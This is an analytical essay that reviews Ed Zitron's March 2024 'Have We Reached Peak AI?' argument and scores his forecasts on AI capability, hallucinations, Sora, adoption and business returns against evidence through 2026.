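# Ed Zitron's "Have We Reached Peak AI?" (March 2024) and how its predictions have fared

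## What Zitron claimed in March 2024

Ed Zitron published the essay *Have We Reached Peak AI?* on 18 March 2024. It is about generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code from patterns learned in existing material. Zitron argued that this software could do little more than it already did, and that few people or businesses had much use for it. He gave the industry three quarters, or about nine months, to prove itself before a crash.

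Zitron published the essay in his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*. He also hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and runs a public relations firm, EZPR, which a Scientific American author note describes as a national agency for technology and business. He was already a public critic of the technology industry. Four days before the essay, The Nation released a podcast episode, *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger w/ Ed Zitron* (2024), in which he discussed why people had soured on technology companies.

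OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, then its best model, a year before the essay. In February 2024 it had shown off Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, but the public could not use it yet. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was still trying to bring down Sora's cost and worried about misinformation in an election year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Sora "much, much more expensive" to run than existing systems, according to The Decoder. The text models already had regular users, such as Doug Belshaw, who wrote in *Anti-AI hyperbole*, a reply to the essay, that he used GPT-4 every day, along with Claude 3 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to speed up brainstorming and turn bullet points into mind maps.

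GPT-4 and Claude 3 are large language models, which predict text. In training, a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. Inference is running the trained model, which answers a user's question by putting together likely pieces of text. In the 10 April podcast episode *Are We At Peak AI?* (2024), Zitron used elephants as an example. ChatGPT says that an elephant is a large mammal because those words are the most likely reply, and Zitron considers this a guess, however good. A hallucination is a false guess that the model presents as correct. The term also covers visual errors, such as a hand with too many fingers.

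### The argument

Zitron's argument proceeds in steps, though he never lays them out and much of the essay is invective. He starts from an interview in which Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* asked Murati what data OpenAI had used to train Sora. Murati replied that it was publicly available or licensed. Asked whether that included YouTube videos, she said, "I'm actually not sure about that," according to a transcript on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). She was also "not confident" about Facebook and Instagram, and declined to go into detail about the picture library Shutterstock, although OpenAI confirmed after the interview that it had used Shutterstock's material. When Stern asked about editing Sora's videos or adding sound, Murati said "eventually". A few weeks later, Bloomberg asked YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, about the use of YouTube videos. Mohan suggested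 asking OpenAI, then seemed to recall that someone already had, according to Fortune (2024).

Zitron took Murati's vagueness as a sign that there was little behind it. He considered that lawyers or publicists might have told her to keep quiet, but thought it more likely that she did not know the answers or knew they would disappoint. Her vagueness is weak evidence of what the models could do, because a company facing copyright suits has good reason to avoid questions about training data, however good its next model is. Zitron's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the press. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Stern in October 2023 that people liked ChatGPT for its "larval reasoning capacity", she did not ask what that meant.

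Zitron then turns from the executives to their customers. Software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe were reporting little revenue from AI, and the payments company Klarna was the only firm he could find with a real gain. He concludes that AI could not do people's jobs. If it could, he argues, "any number of massive, scurrilous firms would be doing so at scale". The argument has some force, since greedy companies would be quick to want those savings, but large companies take years to rebuild their work around new software, and GPT-4 had been out for only a year.

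Zitron then turned to faults he thought nobody knew how to fix. He argued that because the models guess, even later versions would sometimes be wrong. They also used huge amounts of energy and computing power, and ran at a loss. Altman had been saying that AI needed breakthroughs in chips and energy, and Zitron read this as an admission that the current technology was stuck.

Zitron wrote that progress "has unquestionably slowed". This claim matters most for everything after it, but he gives it the least support. His evidence was OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 might have become worse at some tasks, which concerns the upkeep of a model already on sale and is a very weak guide to the next one.

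Zitron argued that if progress had slowed and the faults could not be fixed, the products of March 2024 were close to final. He described them as "efficiency-driving cloud computing software" useful to a fairly small group. He said the market value of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rested partly on the expectation that everybody would soon put AI into everything. Once companies saw that AI offered at most "a few digits of profit growth", he expected the market to collapse and workers to suffer more than the people who had inflated the boom.

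### Questions and forecasts

In the essay's best-known passage, Zitron asks whether present-day AI is simply "the new terms of the present" rather than a preview of better things to come, and whether it can't do much more than this, with nobody able to say when it will. Because these are questions, a defender of Zitron could say that he wasn't forecasting anything. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a critical review from 2026, Dan Luu noticed the same habit in Zitron's interviews. When told that models have improved, Zitron replies "have they?", which is technically not a claim, though Luu thinks that Zitron's overall position makes the meaning plain.

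Later in the essay, Zitron asks what AI can do and answers flatly that it can't do much and won't be able to do much more in future. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, from December 2024, he reprinted the "what if" questions at the top of the piece and told readers he had warned them in March "that generative AI had already peaked". Since he treated his own questions as a prediction, it seems fair to judge them as one.

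Some of the essay's other claims are more hedged than their reputation suggests. Zitron wrote that generative AI could not develop much further "without technology that doesn't (and may never) exist", which leaves room for progress if someone invents that technology. He only "fears" a bad year for the industry. The table quotes his forecasts that can be checked and notes how much confidence he expressed in each.

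| Forecast | Wording | How firmly | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will gain little further capability | "not that much, and not much more in the future" | Flat assertion | None |
| Hallucinations will persist | "You simply cannot fix them. Hallucinations are not going away." | Flat assertion | None |
| Sora will not produce films | "Sora is not going to generate movies." | Flat assertion | None |
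| The industry must prove its worth or crash | "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes" | "I believe" | About the end of 2024 |
| Use will fall and data centres will stand idle | "Once usage drops", "acres of data centers sit unused" | Assertion about what the crash will bring | None of its own |
| Big technology companies will lose revenue | "savaging the revenues of the biggest companies in tech" | Assertion about what the crash will bring | None of its own |
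| An AI company will lose a copyright case, with wide effects | "will lose a copyright lawsuit, causing a brutal reckoning" | Flat assertion | "Eventually" |
| The industry will have a worse year than 2023, a year of heavy layoffs | "a far worse year for the tech industry than we saw in 2023" | "I fear", "could" | No year named |

Only one row has a date, and it is imprecise. The deadline could be mid-December 2024, nine months after publication, or the end of that month, after three full calendar quarters. A larger problem is that Zitron never said what would count as the industry proving itself. The test could be profit or widespread use, and a company could achieve one without the other. Zitron later became warier of dates. Luu quotes a piece in which he decided that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and finds fewer dated forecasts after it.

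"Not much more" is also hard to score, because Zitron didn't specify a measure. A model that did whole categories of work beyond GPT-4's abilities would surely refute the claim, but a small gain on some test would not.

### Three meanings of "peak"

The word "peak" in the title covers three claims. The first is that the models have stopped getting much better at tasks (a capability plateau). The second is that use by people and businesses has stopped growing or never took hold (an adoption plateau). The third is that spending and share prices are higher than later profits can justify and will fall sharply (an investment bubble).

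Any one of these claims could be true without the others. If nobody ever improved on GPT-4, businesses could still spend a decade adopting it, and investors might do well if the cost of running it fell. Models could also keep getting better at mathematics and programming while the number of users stayed flat, because most people have no such problems to solve. Investors could still profit if the few who do have them paid enough. The internet had a bubble without either plateau. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies after the crash of 2000, while connections got faster and the number of people online kept rising.

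Zitron linked the three claims because he thought that one led to the next. In *Bubble Trouble*, the newsletter piece that followed in April, he wrote that the collapse he feared was likely if the next versions of ChatGPT or Claude "fail to make significant leaps in their capabilities", because businesses would then get too little value to cover the costs, and the cloud companies would have no revenue to set against their data centres. On that account, a large improvement in the models would remove the reason to expect a crash.

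Zitron also had a financial argument for the same crash. In the April podcast he said that AI companies made no profit and that "with each new model they become less profitable". If so, better models could make the financial trouble worse. Evidence that the models improved would therefore refute his claim about capability without settling his claim about profitability.

Critics have tended to respond to only one sense of "peak". *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, a 2026 article in The Argument, treats the 2024 writing as a business argument that companies were not really using AI and investors were betting this would change before the cash ran out. Luu cares far more about what the models can do, and would find the collapse of a particular AI company uninteresting by comparison. The essay supports both readings.

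### The April companion pieces

Within a month, Zitron restated the argument at greater length in a newsletter piece, *Bubble Trouble*, and two episodes of his podcast, all from April 2024. The episode *Are We At Peak AI?* deals mostly with technical limits, and *The AI Bubble Is Bursting*, from 12 April, deals mostly with the lack of customers. In *Bubble Trouble*, Zitron wrote that he had hesitated to call AI a bubble until he read about a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a $100 billion supercomputer, though he had used the word twice in March. He also said to watch for slowing orders for Nvidia's chips, which he expected if AI failed to make money for its buyers and sellers, and which would be followed by trouble for the cloud companies.

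In the first episode Zitron gathered the obstacles into four "intractable problems":

- Energy. Citing the *New Yorker*, he put ChatGPT's consumption at more than half a million kilowatt-hours a day, some 17,000 times that of an average American household.
- Computing power. Every answer passes through billions of parameters, on specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.
- Hallucinations, which he considered unavoidable in any system that answers by probability.
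- Training data, which the models need in ever larger amounts.

He called these problems matters of physics and mathematics that nobody could simply outrun. Easing one can worsen another, since more computing power might reduce errors but takes more energy, and a bigger model needs more text to learn from. But the problems are not all intractable in the same sense. Energy and computing power cost money, and engineers can sometimes bring those costs down a long way. Good text may or may not run out, and it is unclear whether other kinds of material could replace it. Hallucinations are the only problem that Zitron argued could have no cure because of the nature of the models.

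The podcast is more careful about hallucinations than the essay. In it, Zitron granted that developers could make hallucinations less likely, and denied only that anyone could eliminate them. Similarly, in *Bubble Trouble* he allowed that more data could improve the visual errors in Sora's output, and pointed out that he had not written "fixed". Luu says Zitron believed at the time that hallucinations were already as low as they would go, but the April pieces don't quite support that. The difference affects the scoring, because a model that still errs, but far less often than GPT-4, would fit Zitron's statement about hallucinations and count heavily against his statement about capability.

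Zitron also claimed that language models cannot generate new knowledge, a limit that is not on the list. He cited a new paper in which Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg of the University of Oxford argued that people form theories about what might happen next, while a language model predicts from past data. Zitron's claim is much stronger than saying that the models make mistakes, and it is easier to test.

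The April pieces differ most from the March essay on training data. In the essay, Zitron treated data mainly as a legal problem. He suspected that OpenAI had trained Sora on other people's videos and expected a lawsuit over it. He thought a company that lost such a case might have to retrain its models from scratch, because data can't be removed from a trained model. In the podcast and *Bubble Trouble*, but not in the essay, he warned that text was running short. He discussed a report that developers might run out of good text within two years, and dismissed synthetic data, which models generate, as a way to fill the gap. He pointed out that licensing deals with publishers could resolve the legal problem but not the shortage, because paying for old articles does not produce new ones.

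## Whether the models stopped improving

Zitron did not explain in March 2024 why AI capabilities would plateau, but in April he argued in *Bubble Trouble* that there was too little text to train on. Pablo Villalobos, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-5 would need at least five times as much training data as GPT-4. He also thought that only a tenth of Common Crawl, the most widely used collection of web pages, was good enough to use. Zitron rejected synthetic data as a solution because models get worse when they learn from other models' output. He concluded that AI could not get past its current level without more good text than existed.

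Villalobos's figure is what GPT-5 would need if OpenAI built it the same way as GPT-4. Zitron treated it as a requirement for any better model, and his argument failed because that turned out to be wrong.

### Model collapse

Zitron based his claim about synthetic data on *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a new dataset of the same size by continuing passages from the articles, trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the result, and repeated the cycle. The text drifted further from the original with each generation, an effect the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

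A bell curve shows why this happens. Suppose someone draws *M* numbers from a curve with variance σ², fits a new curve to them, draws *M* numbers from that curve, and keeps repeating the process. A sample often misses the rarest values, so the next curve tends to have thinner tails. The centre also drifts, and after *n* rounds its expected squared distance from the original centre is *n*σ²/*M*. In the long run the spread shrinks towards zero, leaving a narrow spike away from the original centre.

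In this procedure, each generation's data replaces the data before it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in every round, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested keeping all the data. They trained small language models on simple short stories, and in each generation either replaced the earlier data with new synthetic stories or added the new stories to it. The models' errors grew from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell slightly when it accumulated.

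Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If it is added to the earlier data, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*² times that of the first, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. The newest synthetic data makes up only 1/*n* of the training data in generation *n*, so it adds less error each time.

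Both teams used tiny models, and a model can avoid declining without improving. But new pages on the web mostly add to the old ones rather than replace them. Zitron admitted that he was conflating the synthetic data that companies make on purpose with the machine-written pages that they collect by accident. He was wrong to say that the result was the same either way, because a company that makes its own data can check it and throw out the bad parts.

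### Orion

Zitron's best evidence came in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all struggling to build better models. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes and looked like a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Bloomberg attributed the trouble to a shortage of fresh, high-quality human text. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, Zitron took the report as confirmation that the technology had peaked. He had a fair claim to this, because he had named the same cause seven months earlier, when many in the industry still expected that making models bigger would keep improving them.

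But he also wrongly wrote that Orion was "otherwise known as GPT-5". OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which Altman described as the company's last model without built-in reasoning. GPT-5, which had built-in reasoning, came out that August. The names have confused critics too. Luu first scored one of Zitron's predictions against GPT-5, then decided that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5.

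The Orion reports are good evidence that one method of improvement was yielding smaller gains than before. Zitron drew a much broader conclusion from them: "The models aren't going to get better." He knew OpenAI had another method, because its first reasoning model, o1, had been out since September 2024. He wrote that the company's only other choice was "stapling" this model onto its main one, and that nobody seemed able to say what the result would be.

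### What the data argument missed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The developer starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a test. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its steps. A program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

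The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method in January 2025, along with a model. In *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, Gladstone called that model comparable to those of the big American companies. In one experiment, DeepSeek used no human-written solutions, and the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during training.

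This gets around the shortage of text because the developer instead needs problems with checkable answers, and software can generate many of those. The model's successful attempts are synthetic data, but they don't cause the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues observed, because the checker adds information the model did not have by rejecting wrong answers. Luu, who claims no expertise in machine learning, recalls thinking of several ways to produce better training data within minutes of hearing about such exercises.

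The method is limited because no program can reliably grade an essay or a joke, so one would expect the fastest progress in mathematics and programming. That is roughly what happened, although models also improved in other areas.

### Progress to December 2026

Zitron said AI could not do people's jobs, and the Remote Labor Index measures something close to that. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects, from product design to video animation, that had taken paid professionals about 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while its earlier Claude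 Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

The 2.5% result favors Zitron's argument. A year and a half after his essay, the best AI agents still failed at nearly all of this work, and a company that had tried to replace its freelancers with AI in 2024 would have regretted it. But the jump since then is very hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in March 2024.

Mathematics offers a test of Zitron's claim that language models cannot generate new knowledge. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so some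 of the credit is his, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

No training text contained this proof. It counts as new knowledge if mathematicians' proofs do, since those also only draw out what the axioms already imply. The proof is a weaker test of Felin and Holweg's argument, because no computer can check a theory about the future in advance.

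Pretraining loss bears most directly on the data argument. It measures a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, during the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text. If good text had run out, improvement should have slowed here first. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR then calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size and data, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's curve shows that improvement in pretraining, which had disappointed with Orion, has since sped up, but it covers only code and doesn't show the cause.

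### Hallucinations

As Zitron predicted, nobody has eliminated hallucinations. He also thought they kept AI out of serious work. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, he called them "a non-starter for a great many business tasks" because those tasks need high reliability.

Errors have become much rarer in some areas. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested this and 49 other well-known findings about language models on 20 models. Given the same prompts, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely invented a citation, though some other models still do. The paper counted 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, including findings that models hallucinate in specialist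 subjects and invent names for software packages. The invented package names still pose a smaller version of the risk Zitron warned about in *Bubble Trouble*, that an attacker can publish malicious software under such a name and wait for someone to install it.

Fake references have spread through the medical literature. Fortune (2026) reported that the share of biomedical papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers think AI is closely associated with the rise, although it did not write all of the fake references. The share can rise even while the models improve, if many more authors use AI, or use older models, and few check the output. Journalists have the same problem. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in May, the *New York Times* admitted printing an AI's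 summary of a Canadian politician's views as if it were a quotation, and said that the reporter should have checked it.

A new test from Google, Humanity's First Exam, measures how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 such questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all the variants correctly on every try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

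The scores understate how models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Even so, the results support Zitron's complaint that a model may get something right one day and wrong the next.

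Small error rates also add up. If each step of a twenty-step job goes right 97% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the job will finish without a mistake only about 54% of the time. But people or software often catch the errors. A programmer can have an AI rewrite its code until it passes its tests, which Luu recommended in 2024, when the models were far worse. The Riemann proof is the extreme case, since Lean would have rejected it for one false step in 17 million lines.

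Whether hallucinations prevent models from doing a job depends largely on how much effort it takes to check the result. Models that still make mistakes already do very valuable work when checking is easy, as in much of programming and mathematics. Zitron's objection is still fairly strong for jobs that take almost as long to check as to do, which may include summarizing a long legal file.

### Sora and films

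OpenAI released Sora to paying customers in December 2024, within the year, as Murati had promised. It made clips of up to 20 seconds. A second version in September 2025 added sound, which Murati had said would come "eventually". In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down.

Zitron's forecast that Sora would not generate movies therefore held up, at least in that nobody could type in a description and get a feature film. He also called such products "dead on arrival", a claim that looks more accurate after the closure than it did when Sora was popular. But his reason for the forecast has fared badly. He expected Sora to keep producing deformed creatures and doubted that its visual errors would measurably improve within a year.

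AI video in general got much better, and studios use it, mainly for single shots. Netflix put a generated shot of a collapsing building into its 2025 series *El Eternauta*, the first generated footage in one of its finished productions. Luu says that AI footage is already disrupting cheaper kinds of video work and expects it to spread to more expensive kinds. When an interviewer pressed Zitron on whether AI had improved, he replied that you wouldn't make a movie with it. He had set a much lower bar in 2024, when he doubted that the visual errors would go away.

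### Zitron's position in 2026

In January 2026 Zitron was still saying that the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu quotes this remark and dismisses it as obviously false. It was false, because during 2025 reasoning went from a feature of a few models to a standard one, and Google's AI reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the leading university programming contest.

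By August, Zitron (2026) had conceded in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* that language models can do "more" than they used to and can speed up small, manageable pieces of work. He objects that nobody can trust them to be right every time, even at things they mostly get right, and that the extra abilities involve giving "a mindless software tool" access to a person's files, which it may delete. An AI tool he used installed a modification for the game Minecraft, which he found useful, but then broke several things when he asked it to make a controller work with the menus.

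None of this makes his March 2024 forecast that AI would do "not much more in the future" correct. Zitron has in effect repeated that forecast, imagining that in another year AI will be doing "the same thing, I guess?" The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, which gives little reason to agree with him.

His warning against handing over a whole job has held up better. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails to produce acceptable work on about 59% of the index's projects, and a client would have to inspect every result to find the acceptable ones.

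## Whether people and businesses took up AI

Trying AI, using it, paying for it and profiting from it are different things, but in his March 2024 essay Zitron treats evidence about one as if it settled the others. People can try an AI tool once and never open it again, or use it every day without paying, and a company can pay for thousands of subscriptions and earn nothing from them.

### The evidence in the essay

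Zitron's weakest evidence concerns his acquaintances. He wrote that in the past year he had met only one person who used ChatGPT, a writer looking for synonyms. Belshaw, who used it daily, replied that he did not think Zitron was telling the truth. Zitron may well have been telling the truth, but one man's acquaintances are a poor guide to everybody else. A Pew Research Center survey in February 2024 found that 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Zitron's circle was therefore unusual, though three quarters of adults had not tried the industry's most famous product more than a year after its release.

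Zitron had better evidence for a plateau in adoption in another 2024 article, which simianwords, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, has quoted. He wrote that ChatGPT had 1.6 billion visits in January 2024, which was 11% below its peak and not far ahead of Microsoft's search engine Bing.

The essay cites the accounting firm KPMG as a large customer, which had bought 47,000 subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. KPMG got a large discount on the list price of $30 a month and had not worked out what the software was worth to its staff. It wanted its staff to be able to answer clients' questions about AI. Zitron was right that such a sale is poor evidence of use. Copilot has since sold slowly, given Microsoft's reach. In January 2026 Microsoft counted 15 million paid seats among some 450 million business subscribers to its office software, or about 3%.

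Zitron also cited three companies that sell AI features to businesses. Salesforce's finance chief expected no "material contribution" from AI in the coming financial year, ServiceNow's finance chief said the revenue was "not going to be huge", and Adobe's shares had fallen because its AI products earned so little. This is stronger evidence, because executives have an incentive to promote AI. But it covered only about a year of sales, and most of the products were only months old.

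Zitron's reading of Adobe and ServiceNow held up for at least another year and a half. Adobe said in September 2025 that products built around AI were bringing in more than $250 million a year, about 1% of its revenue. It also reported over $5 billion in sales that AI had "influenced", which includes older products with AI features added. In January 2026, ServiceNow put its AI contracts at $600 million a year, roughly 5% of its subscription revenue.

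Salesforce is harder to judge. In late 2024 it launched Agentforce, a line of AI agents that answer customers and carry out office tasks. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's agents and AI features carried out 7.2 billion tasks in the latest quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period. Salesforce had previously put combined yearly revenue from Agentforce and Data 360 at about $3.9 billion, which would be about 8% of the company's revenue. But Data 360 is a system for organising customer records, which a business might buy without wanting an AI agent.

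Jadeja (2026) points out in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* that Salesforce has stopped reporting Agentforce's revenue, so investors can't tell whether Agentforce's growth is speeding up or slowing down. Salesforce's overall revenue growth has not sped up if an acquisition is excluded. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue growth of 13% for the quarter, but $470 million of the quarter's revenue came from Informatica, which Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, growth would have been about 8%, compared with 11% in the financial year that ended just before Zitron's essay.

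### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

The essay cites only one experiment on AI at work, by Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Zitron reported that consultants who used GPT-4 to solve business problems did 23% worse than those without it, even after being warned about its limits. The figure is correct but covers only half of the experiment.

In *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment they ran with researchers from several business schools. They recruited 758 of BCG's junior consultants and randomly assigned each to one of two sets of tasks, and then to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 after half an hour of training. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to measure their ability. Good work counted towards the consultants' bonuses, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

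Zitron's 23% comes from the business problem. The consultants had to decide which of a fictional clothing company's three brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with executives. The problem had one right answer, and the researchers designed it to be hard enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews.

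Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants got the right answer without AI, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after training. If the two GPT-4 groups were the same size, 65.3% of their members were right, which is 19 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms, below the group without AI. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident, even though it included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning.

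In the other task, consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market, planned its launch, and wrote slogans and a press release. About 90% of those with GPT-4 improved, and the quality of their work was 40% higher than that of the group without it. According to Harvard Business School, the gain was about 32% in the version a journal published in 2026, and the work also went about 25% faster. The weaker half of the consultants gained the most. People who heavily edited GPT-4's draft tended to get lower marks than people who pasted it in. However, the ideas of those who used GPT-4 were, as a group, 41% less varied than the ideas of those who didn't.

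Neither result is an estimate of how much GPT-4 helped consultants overall, because the researchers chose one task it would do well and one it would do badly. The graders also judged the shoe plans on creativity and writing, not on sales. Zitron used the 23% to support his claim that replacing workers with AI had gone terribly, but the experiment didn't replace any workers. The participants had to decide how far to trust GPT-4, and many trusted it on the wrong task. A company that read the full results in 2023 would have had good reason to use GPT-4 for some work and to take time to find out which work it suited.

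### Whether firms would already have replaced people

That delay matters because Zitron's argument from the lack of mass replacement of workers holds only if firms would have acted within about a year of getting GPT-4.

Businesses have taken up other useful technologies much more slowly than AI, so low early use doesn't mean that a technology doesn't work. Paul David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Owners had built their factories around a steam engine turning long shafts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor saved them little. The large gains came after about 1920, when new factories gave each machine its own motor and managers could rearrange the work.

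There are other reasons why a capable tool might not lead to mass layoffs. Most jobs mix tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly, as the consultants found. A firm may have to check the output, protect confidential data or answer to a regulator. It may also keep its staff and produce more, or shrink by not replacing people who leave, which attracts far less attention than layoffs.

Klarna behaved much like the firms Zitron had in mind. In February 2024 it said its chatbot was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). Klarna expected its profit to improve by $40 million that year. Zitron rightly pointed out that this was an estimate, not money already earned.

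Klarna laid off workers and paused hiring, but in May 2025 it went back to recruiting human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers from Klarna's bot and that it could not deal with complicated questions. Leggett called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Klarna disputes that customers were less satisfied. By November 2025 it said the bot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

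Even so, CX Dive reported that Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. But the number of active customers rose 32% over the same period, so the cost per customer fell by about a tenth. The $60 million saving seems real but small, since it is less than 7% of Klarna's revenue in the later quarter alone.

Klarna (2026) also credits AI-enabled productivity for a company-wide 104% rise in revenue and 49% fall in headcount from late 2022 to late 2025. AI can't explain all of that, because the period begins more than a year before the chatbot launched. Klarna still made a net loss in the third quarter of 2026, though a smaller one than a year earlier. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributes the better results to higher payment volume and slower growth in transaction costs.

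Klarna's bot took over most of the simple questions and left the hard ones to people. So a model can do a large share of the tasks in a job before a firm can do without the people in that job, and Zitron's argument doesn't account for this. His argument would get stronger each year if the models stayed the same, because firms would have had more time to reorganise. But the models have changed so much since 2024 that many firms are still learning to use ones that are only months old.

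### Use since 2024

Zitron expected usage to drop. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million, far more than the "relatively small niche of people" in the essay, though only about 50 million, or one in eighteen, paid for a subscription.

Zitron repeated the mistake with Google's Gemini. When Google forecast 500 million users, he called the number so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million users by the end of the year, according to Luu. Google can raise the number of users by putting Gemini into products that people already use, but Zitron had accused the company of pushing AI into everything, so he had little reason to find the forecast unrealistic.

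Businesses have been slower than individuals to take up AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use it, and about 5% said they did in February 2024, a month before the essay. By December 2026 the share was a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Part of the rise is due to a change in late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI in any part of the business instead of only in making goods or providing services. The survey also counts older kinds of AI and firms that use AI for only one small job.

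Gallup surveys workers instead of firms. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21% in 2023. Only 16% used it daily, though that was four times the share in mid-2024. Both surveys show that adoption did not plateau in March 2024. But most American workers do not use AI in a typical working day, and many of the 53% may have used it only for minor tasks such as tidying up an email.

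Programmers took up AI earlier and more thoroughly. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Copilot product KPMG bought, already had 1.3 million paying subscribers in January 2024. The essay does not mention them, though they were the best evidence at the time that some people would pay for generative AI. Two years later Copilot had 4.7 million, and it also had strong competitors. Zitron thought one of them, Cursor, had no realistic buyer, but Luu notes that it sold for $60 billion. Luu also describes using AI to build a faster text-search tool with only minutes of human effort, and guesses that hiring experts to do this would once have cost at least a million dollars. Better models are part of the reason for this growth, and programmers can also test the code that AI writes for them.

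### Whether businesses profited

Critics of AI often cite a 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the claim that 95% of organisations get no return from AI. The report, *The GenAI Divide* by Aditya Challapally and colleagues, draws on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers at conferences and a review of some 300 public AI projects. The 5% counted as successful had put a specialised AI tool into use and seen a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit.

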